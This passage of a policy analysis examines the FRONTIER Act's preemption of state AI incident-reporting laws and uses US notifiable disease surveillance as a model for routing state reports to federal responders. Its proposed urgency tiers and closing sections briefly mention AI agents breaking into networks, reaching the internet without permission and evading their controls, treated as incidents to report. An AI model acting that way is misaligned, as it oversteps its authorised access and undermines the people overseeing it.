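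The time limit had one advantage for states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the June draft's federal reporting and audit duties would also have lapsed after three years, forcing Congress to revisit the whole arrangement. Under H.R. 9925, states could regain their authority only if Congress passed another law.

### What states could no longer require

Section 9(b) of H.R. 9925 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three subjects. One of them is the reporting of safety or security incidents to any government body. States could still:

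- enforce general laws that don't target AI developers;
- regulate businesses that use AI, such as hospitals and banks;
- protect children from harm by AI systems;
- set rules for AI that the state itself buys or uses.

The word "new" may make it unclear whether the bill preempts state laws already in force. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says section 9 is aimed at state frontier-safety laws and lists California's, New York's and Illinois's as examples. But a court would start with the text, and a state could argue that a duty already in force when Congress acted isn't new. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable analysis, describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws". California and the developers could spend a year in court over whether SB 53 still applied.

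The ban on state reporting duties is also wider than the federal duty that would replace them. The federal duty covers frontier models, while the ban covers incidents involving any "AI model", and the ban's first category isn't limited to catastrophic risks. Section 9(b) might therefore block a state from requiring the maker of a small diagnostic model to report errors that endangered patients, even if the model was far below the federal threshold and its maker had no duty to report to Commerce. ARI warned in its response to the bill that courts might apply the ban to laws on safety issues for patients and consumers.

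ARI also objects that preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up the channel for receiving reports. If the president signed the bill on 1 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, and CISA's record with CIRCIA suggests that Commerce could miss it. The bill doesn't settle whether developers would have to report earlier incidents once the channel opened. One supporter of the bill, quoted in a press release on Capitol Releases, asked the sponsors to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. This would be an easy amendment, and there is no obvious argument against it.

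Courts could also strike down some of the federal duties. Technology companies have challenged state laws that make them publish information, and *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the bill ties preemption to the survival of its transparency rules. A confidential report to a government office would probably be easier to defend than a requirement to publish, but one sentence making section 9 depend on the federal duties would remove the risk of preemption surviving without them.

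### Attempts to preempt state law since 2025

Unlike several earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws, the FRONTIER Act offers something in exchange for them. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's SB 53 became law less than three months later. If the moratorium had survived, California and the federal government would probably have had no incident reports to receive.

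In November 2025 President Trump wrote that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The order couldn't repeal a state law by itself. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made that point since the week Trump signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). New York and Illinois went ahead with their reporting laws in 2026.

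The administration had more success in Utah. HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. No federal office began receiving the reports Utah would have collected.

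On 20 March the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the framework opposed creating a new federal rulemaking body. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary with broad power to make rules, so Trump may find it hard to accept even in its original form.

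Other proposals have paired preemption with a federal recipient for incident reports. An earlier plan from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would have had developers and their employees report incidents anonymously to Homeland Security and would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk, according to her office's summary. Anthropic's draft bill also pairs preemption with federal reporting, but the reports would go to Commerce.

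Anthropic has reasons to like this arrangement, since it would file one report instead of three and already wants a statute that limits how Commerce can shut down a model. But a company that only wanted to avoid reporting would be better off with a moratorium, or with no federal law and a weak state definition. The draft is some evidence that at least one large developer thinks a federal reporting duty is worth having.

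### One theft under four outcomes

The theft of a private developer's model weights, confirmed on Monday 7 December 2026, shows what is at stake. Nobody has been hurt, and the developer has no security clearance or defence contract.

| Outcome | Who must hear about the theft | By when | Could a state ask for more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Nobody | No deadline | Yes |
| State duties barred, no federal recipient | Nobody | No deadline | No |
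| Federal ceiling | The under secretary; attorneys general who opt in get copies | 10 December | No |
| Federal floor | The under secretary; also any state with a stricter rule | 10 December for the under secretary | Yes |

Without a federal law, the developer could choose not to report the theft of its weights, at least until the CIRCIA rule takes effect. If California's legislature widened its definition of a reportable incident to cover all thefts of weights, Cal OES would receive a report of this one, but it would still not have to tell anyone in the federal government.

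**State duties barred, no federal recipient.** At first the outcome would be the same, since no state was entitled to a report anyway. But suppose the thieves used the stolen model in March to attack a water system, and people died. California's duty would normally apply at that point, because the theft would have resulted in deaths. If Congress had barred the state duty and Commerce's channel was not yet open, the developer would have no duty under any AI law to explain where the attackers got their model. California also could not widen its definition in the meantime. A new moratorium, a gap in the FRONTIER Act's timetable or a court ruling against the Act's federal duties could lead to this outcome.

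Under a federal ceiling, if the reporting channel were open, the developer would have to report the theft by Thursday 10 December. Commerce could then consider export controls on the group behind it. The California and New York attorneys general would get copies of the report if they had opted in. The FBI might not hear about the theft unless Commerce contacted it. If the first report was too vague to be useful, California could not demand a better one under its own law. SB 53's clause for accepting an equivalent federal rule would no longer matter.

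Under a federal floor, the developer would have the same deadline for reporting to Commerce. At first it would not have to report to any state, because no current state law covers a theft that hurts nobody. If a state later required a report of such a theft within 24 hours, or weekly updates, it could enforce that requirement, and the developer would have to file with both Commerce and the state.

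A federal ceiling with a working reporting channel would be far better than the current arrangement for this theft. The most important difference is between the second and third outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether Commerce has an office open and staffed on the day state duties end.

### One national channel or several

In a joint Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan called many of the state efforts "serious work" but argued that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". That is the best argument for a single federal channel. When a foreign intelligence service steals a model, the useful responses are federal. With a single channel, a company would file once during an intrusion instead of three times, and there would be fewer copies of the report to steal. An official who received every report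 on the same form could also notice that two developers had lost model weights in the same way.

The industry's argument is broader and applies less well to incident reports. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Very few small businesses train models with 10^26 operations. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and three state reporting duties for a handful of developers can account for very little of it.

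One argument for keeping state channels is that the federal one may be unreliable. The federal government has already cancelled one reporting duty for AI developers, and CAISI has struggled to keep a director. If a future secretary neglected the reports or had a reason to suppress one, a state with its own copy could still ask questions. Under the opt-in, attorneys general receive copies only as long as Commerce keeps sending them.

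States can also correct mistakes sooner than Congress can. Under a ceiling, any flaw in the federal definition would bind every state until Congress fixed it. Fiefia, who plans to bring his Utah bill back, told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was objecting to a three-year ban, and the ban in H.R. 9925 has no end date.

Most of the arguments for uniformity support a common form, a common deadline and a single place to file, but not barring states from asking about something the federal form leaves out. Congress could require developers to file once with Commerce and have the system immediately copy each report to the FBI, CISA and any state that wants it. States could then ask follow-up questions if they needed more. Developers would lose some certainty, since a state might ask for a great deal, but most states would have little reason to do so if the national form were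 good enough for them.

Butler similarly suggested on the panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and rely on the ordinary rule that federal law prevails in a direct conflict to resolve any remaining disagreements.

### Trahan's rewrite and the new Congress

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption", which would override state laws that protect people less than the federal bill does and keep those that protect them more. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it isn't known whether the revised bill would require Commerce to share reports with the FBI.

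Unlike a federal ceiling, a federal floor leaves more protective state laws in place, so someone must decide which laws qualify. New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million but requires a report of stolen model weights only after someone has been hurt. H.R. 9925 requires a report of every theft and caps fines at $1 million a day. A court comparing the two laws as a whole could find either one more protective. If it compared them clause by clause, New York might keep its fines but lose its definition of a reportable incident. The bill could specify which method applies or leave the decision to an official.

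Rep. Jay Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without him. His office's July announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, promoted the original bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A federal floor would lose much of that uniformity, since companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

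Democrats will control the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 when the new Congress meets in January, according to Lau and colleagues. Ted Lieu, the co-author of the AI Kill Switch Act, will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. He has said that he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling on state law, and he is drafting one on testing, audits and disclosure that would set a floor instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A bill that sets a ceiling is therefore unlikely to pass the House.

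To pass a federal floor, Democrats would have to win over at least four Senate Republicans, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. They would then need the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Jung, of the free-market think tank TechFreedom, argued in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise. After the November elections, a federal floor would require one too.

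The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's record from September shows no action after that. Like the narrower bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027. If Trahan and Obernolte each introduced a new version, both bills would probably direct reports to Commerce, but they would differ on whether California could keep collecting its own.

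## Notifiable disease surveillance as a model for passing state reports to federal responders

If Congress passes nothing, or sets a minimum standard that leaves state laws in place, federal agencies will keep depending on states to forward AI incident reports. Public health has worked in a similar way for more than a century. Doctors and laboratories must report certain diseases to their state, and the states notify the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), although no general federal law requires them to.

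### From the clinic to the state

State law determines which diseases a doctor, hospital or laboratory must report. Reporting requirements predate the United States. *Tracking COVID-19*, a Congressional Research Service report (Sekar and Napili, 2020), cites a 1741 Rhode Island law that required tavern keepers to report customers with contagious diseases.

The most serious diseases must be reported by phone. In Wisconsin, for example, an identified or suspected case of anthrax must be phoned in to the local health officer immediately, even if nobody has died. A written or electronic report must follow within 24 hours, according to Waukesha County's *Diseases Reportable at the State and National Level*.

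The health department then investigates. Iowa HHS's *Initial Follow-up Timelines for Infectious Disease Investigations* has staff start immediately for anthrax, within a day for cholera and within three days for cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection. Health departments can also close premises where they believe a disease is still spreading, according to an archived CDC page, *Data Collection*. State or local staff have usually begun checking a case by the time it reaches the federal government.

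### From the state to CDC

The state then voluntarily sends CDC a record of the case without the patient's name, which CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* calls "case notification". Sixty health departments take part: those of the 50 states, New York City, Washington DC, five territories and three Pacific island countries with close ties to the United States. The system covers about 120 conditions, according to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* (2025), a filing with the White House budget office.

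The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE) and CDC agree on the list of nationally notifiable conditions. A government epidemiologist sponsors a written proposal, specialists review it, and health departments vote on it at an annual conference. They weigh how severe the condition is, how easily it spreads and whether it can be prevented. They also agree on case definitions so that every state counts cases the same way.

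A vote to make a condition nationally notifiable expresses a consensus that every state should require reports under its own law and send them to CDC, but it does not bind any state. Some states have never done this for coccidioidomycosis, a fungal infection also known as Valley fever, so CDC receives no cases from them, according to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*. The council can also agree on a standard definition without urging every state to collect the data, as it did in 2024 for firearm injuries, which only four states required anyone to report.

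State health officers first discussed disease surveillance with the Surgeon General at a conference in 1903. By 1912 the states had a list of 15 notifiable diseases, five of them to be sent immediately by telegraph and ten by monthly letter. The protocol for 2026 from CDC (2026) still sorts diseases by urgency:

| Tier | Examples | How soon the state should notify CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely urgent | Smallpox; anthrax from an unknown source; plague, if someone may have released it deliberately | By phone within 4 hours, then electronically by the next business day |
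| Urgent | Measles; polio; naturally occurring anthrax that is responding to treatment | By phone within 24 hours, then in the next regular electronic transmission |
| Routine | Lyme disease; salmonellosis; cyclosporiasis | Electronically in the next reporting cycle, usually within a week |

The time limit starts when a case meets the notification criteria. The protocol also specifies how sure the state has to be about a case. A measles case must be confirmed, but a probable case of smallpox is enough, and so is a suspected case of Ebola.

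The United States may also have to report a serious enough event to the World Health Organization (WHO). CDC assesses the event under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on cross-border health threats, and alerts the operations centre of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). WHO members have 48 hours to assess the risk, then 24 hours to report a potential international emergency.

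It is unclear whether this duty still binds the United States, which announced in January that it had completed its withdrawal from the organization (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). Just Security noted that the treaty's official depositary still listed the country as a party, and the country had not paid its outstanding dues, although a 1948 act of Congress required it to. Officials plan to share disease data through agreements with individual countries instead (Goodman, *Trump administration completes US' split from the World Health Organization*, 2026).

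### Anthrax in Florida, 2001

The first anthrax case of the 2001 letter attacks shows how quickly these steps can happen. On 2 October a hospital in Palm Beach County, Florida, admitted Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a tabloid publisher. A doctor saw bacteria resembling anthrax in Stevens's spinal fluid and called the county health department the same day. The hospital's samples went to a state laboratory in Jacksonville, part of a network that CDC helped set up in 1999 to prepare for bioterrorism.

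By 4 October the state laboratory and CDC had both confirmed anthrax, and CDC was sending investigators to Florida. Stevens died the next day. On 7 October, after tests found spores at his workplace, officials closed the building. The FBI investigated the attacks as a crime while CDC looked for other people who might need antibiotics.

The federal government therefore had people on the way about two days after a doctor became suspicious. Under the 2026 protocol, Florida would be expected to phone CDC within four hours of the case meeting the criteria.

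The weakness was in recognising the disease. Several people in New York and New Jersey had already developed skin anthrax from letters posted in September, but nobody had diagnosed it, so a faster call from Florida would not have helped them. Most of the delay in the AI incidents of 2026 also came before anyone knew there was something to report.

### Why states share without being forced to

One reason is that routine sharing now takes states little work. Each record must include 12 standard pieces of information, and CDC's software rejects any record that lacks one. All 50 states send at least some records automatically, which CDC estimates takes a state about 20 minutes a week. Correcting the figures at the end of the year takes about 75 hours.

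CDC helps pay for the reporting systems of all 60 health departments through a funding agreement. It also funds CSTE, the body that decides what states should send to CDC. Sekar and Napili report that about a third of CDC's grant awards in 2016 went to surveillance programmes, mostly at state and local health departments.

States also benefit from sharing their records. CDC's *Public Health Data Authority* points out that a health department's powers end at its borders while outbreaks cross them. If people in Kansas and Ohio fall ill after eating the same brand of lettuce, each state may miss the connection if it sees only its own cases. CDC can compare the cases, alert other states and provide laboratory tests or investigators. A state that expects to need this help has a good reason to share its records.

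Patients' privacy is a smaller obstacle because states remove names before sending records to CDC. States have accepted the risk that the remaining details, which can include a date of birth and a county, might identify someone, even though CDC has no formal assurance of confidentiality for the system.

### What failed during COVID-19

The pandemic brought far more cases than the system could handle. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found in its 2022 review *Public Health Emergencies* that states had reported case counts inconsistently because they lacked common data standards, so CDC had trouble comparing them. Some state health departments could not exchange data with CDC electronically. One official described faxing documents, copying them and carrying them from place to place. More than 15 years earlier, Congress had ordered HHS to build a national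 network for near real-time health data, but the network still did not exist.

CSTE and CDC made COVID-19 nationally notifiable in April 2020, about three months after the first confirmed American case. The shared case definition did not enable states' computer systems to exchange data with one another.

CDC also lacked the power to demand data. Its own figures, which CDC published to argue for that power, compare reporting before and after it became compulsory:

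- In July 2020, 60% of hospitals were reporting their capacity, such as available beds and ventilators. The agency that runs Medicare made reporting compulsory in September, and the share rose to 100%.
- CDC had been receiving no COVID-19 laboratory results from the states. After HHS required laboratories to report test results to state and local health departments in June 2020, it received up to 1.5 million a day.
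- Reporting of vaccination data by nursing homes rose from 20% to 100% after a federal rule in May 2021.

The laboratory order probably does not explain all of the increase in test results, because health departments were improving their electronic links in the same period. The hospital figure is stronger evidence, because four in ten hospitals were not reporting during a national emergency, four months after CDC began asking them to.

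In each case the federal government required the hospitals, laboratories and nursing homes that had the information to report it, but it did not require state health departments to do so. Laboratory results still went to the states first, and the states passed them on voluntarily.

Most of the new powers were temporary or narrow. Congress gave HHS authority over laboratories only for the duration of the emergency, which ended in May 2023. In a 2022 review of its own performance, CDC acknowledged "some large, public mistakes" and recommended mandatory data reporting. The Health Innovation Alliance (2022), an industry coalition, replied that the agency should not be able to demand "any data it wants from anyone it wants." Republicans on a House committee wanted a fuller account of CDC's planned reforms before considering more authority for the agency, according to Vote Smart's *EC Republicans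 Press CDC for Information Related to Reorganization Plan*.

By 2024 CDC was working on common data standards instead. Roll Call's *CDC moves forward on data sharing without Congress* (2024) quoted Mandy Cohen, then the CDC director, as saying, "We don't need Congress or more money." The agency still has no general authority to make states or hospitals report to it.

### When the federal agency is the weak point

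A voluntary system also depends on states trusting the agency that receives their data. In 2026 Pennsylvania attributed two deaths to measles. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. questioned the finding, and CDC, which usually defers to the state, removed the deaths from its website. Anne Zink, a former president of the association of state health officials, described "a breakdown in the coordination and trust" between states and the federal government (Texas Public Radio's *As diseases loom, CDC's response to measles deaths stirs fears* (2026)). The public could still learn about the deaths because Pennsylvania had made its own finding.

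Federal officials can also choose to collect or publish less data. In September 2025, HHS paused a CDC project that would have published real-time data on 127 notifiable diseases, according to the Silencing Science Tracker's *HHS Indefinitely Pauses CDC Infectious Disease Data Project* (2025). The Trump administration also cut back FoodNet, a programme in which ten states must report foodborne infections to CDC. States no longer have to report six of the pathogens, including listeria, which kills as many as 30% of people diagnosed with it.

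In the summer of 2026, cyclospora, the parasite that causes cyclosporiasis, sickened thousands of people before federal investigators identified a suspected source. *Cyclospora Boosts Fears That Worse Foodborne Outbreaks Are Ahead* (Wells and Armour, 2026) cites food safety experts who said that cuts to public health had hobbled the response. HHS disputes this, saying the cuts did not affect the Food and Drug Administration's investigators (Becker's Hospital Review, *Public health cuts raise risk of deadlier foodborne illness outbreaks, experts say*, 2026).

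These cases strengthen the argument for keeping a state copy of AI incident reports even if a federal channel opens.

### How the model could work for AI

Croxton and colleagues' AI incident hub would take reports directly at a national body, bypassing the states. The adverse-event reporting that Daniel Ho recommended would do the same if it followed the government's system for problems with medicines. Disease surveillance fits current AI law better, because companies must already report to states that may forward those reports.

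The first step would be a small council where officials from Cal OES, New York's DIGIT and the Illinois emergency management agency, with CISA and the FBI present, could agree on a common form, a shared reference number and a list of incidents to forward. Three state offices could settle a list in weeks, whereas CSTE brings together 60 health departments and votes once a year.

The council could not by itself widen what companies must report, because the legislatures put those definitions in statute. It could recommend changes, as CSTE does, and each state could then amend its own law. In the meantime it could set deadlines for forwarding:

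| Tier | What might qualify | Notice to a federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely urgent | Suspected theft of model weights by a foreign state; agents still active inside another organisation's network; expert help to someone making a pathogen | By phone within 4 hours |
| Urgent | A break-in by an agent that the developer has since stopped | By phone within 24 hours |
| Routine | Near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission | In a weekly electronic report |

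The deadlines would start when the state received a report. In Wisconsin the first call about anthrax is immediate, but a California developer usually has 15 days to file. If Cal OES then called the FBI within four hours, the call could still come more than two weeks after the developer discovered the incident. Most of the examples in the table would also not lead to a state report under the current definitions unless someone had been hurt. Copying the disease system's deadlines for states to notify federal agencies would achieve little unless developers also had to report sooner and report more kinds of incidents.

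Cal OES and DIGIT could promise to meet these deadlines without a new federal law, though California's duty to weigh the security risks first would mean some exceptions.

#### Could Congress require states to forward reports?

Congress might not be able to order states to pass their reports to federal responders. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local police officers carry out background checks on gun buyers for a federal programme. The Court left open whether Congress may require states merely to provide information. A law telling Cal OES to forward every report within 24 hours would probably lead to a lawsuit on that question.

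Congress could avoid the problem by paying states that agree to report. FoodNet is the closest precedent, because states choose to take part and must report once they do. A federal grant could fund reporting staff and a secure electronic link in each state that agreed to meet the deadlines. New York needs the money less, because DFS charges large developers for the cost of its office, but Cal OES might welcome it. Current federal policy does the opposite, since President Trump's 2025 order puts some states' broadband money at risk over their AI laws.

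### Where the comparison breaks down

Disease surveillance draws on thousands of doctors, hospitals and laboratories. A doctor and a laboratory often report the same case separately, so one may catch what the other misses, and neither is usually admitting a mistake. An AI developer reports on itself, is often the only party that knows about an incident, and may face a lawsuit or an export-control letter because of its report. Voluntary sharing between governments can work only if the developer files an honest report.

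Because there are few frontier developers, federal officials would also use AI incident reports differently from disease reports. CDC can find an outbreak by noticing that several states have each sent a few similar cases, and an individual record seldom matters much. A report of a single theft of model weights could be the most important of the year, so an official has to read and respond to it individually. A federal office could still look for links between incidents, such as two developers breached through the same software, but it would have too few cases for statistics to be much use.

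#### Removing names

CDC loses little when a report leaves out the patient's name, since the state can find the patient. The FBI, however, would need to know which company's weights had been stolen, because its agents would have to examine that company's servers. Removing the company's name might not hide its identity anyway. If the notice described a theft from a San Francisco laboratory with a new model that was unusually good at biology, most people in the industry could guess the company.

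The states could instead send the full report to the FBI and a version without the company's name or model details to CISA, which would use it to warn other developers.

Trade secrets and intelligence make the full version of a report more dangerous to copy than a disease record. They also make it harder for federal agencies to share findings with states in return, which keeps states cooperating. CDC can tell Ohio what it learned from Kansas's cases, but if the NSA traced stolen weights to a foreign intelligence service, it might be unable to tell Cal OES anything. A state that hears nothing back may stop calling. Security clearances for a few officials in each state office would help, and the federal government already sponsors clearances for state officials who work on terrorism.

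#### Two or three states

The federal government could lose its main source of AI incident reports if Cal OES stopped forwarding them, because many leading developers have their headquarters in California. New York could fill some of the gap. By comparison, CDC would lose a small part of its national data if Iowa's health department stopped sending records.

Three states are also easier to deal with than 60 jurisdictions. A federal duty officer could know everyone who might call, and a yearly exercise would test whether they could reach one another at night.

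#### Who would respond

In Florida, CDC could confirm the anthrax in its own laboratories and send epidemiologists trained for outbreaks. No federal AI agency has a comparable field staff. CAISI has no power to enter a company, and neither the FBI nor CISA specialises in working out why an AI agent evaded its controls.

A joint team could cover much of this. FBI agents would secure the evidence, CISA would look for other victims, and CAISI would examine the model with the developer's permission. The 2001 investigation also combined a criminal inquiry with a technical one. But the three agencies would need to agree before an incident on who leads, and CAISI would need staff it could spare from testing.

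State offices have even less capacity to investigate. In disease surveillance, the state step is worth the delay because local staff interview patients, confirm the diagnosis and start controlling the outbreak. Cal OES only reviews a short statement. Sending a report there first would delay the federal response without telling federal officials much more, which is another reason to send each report to both governments at once.
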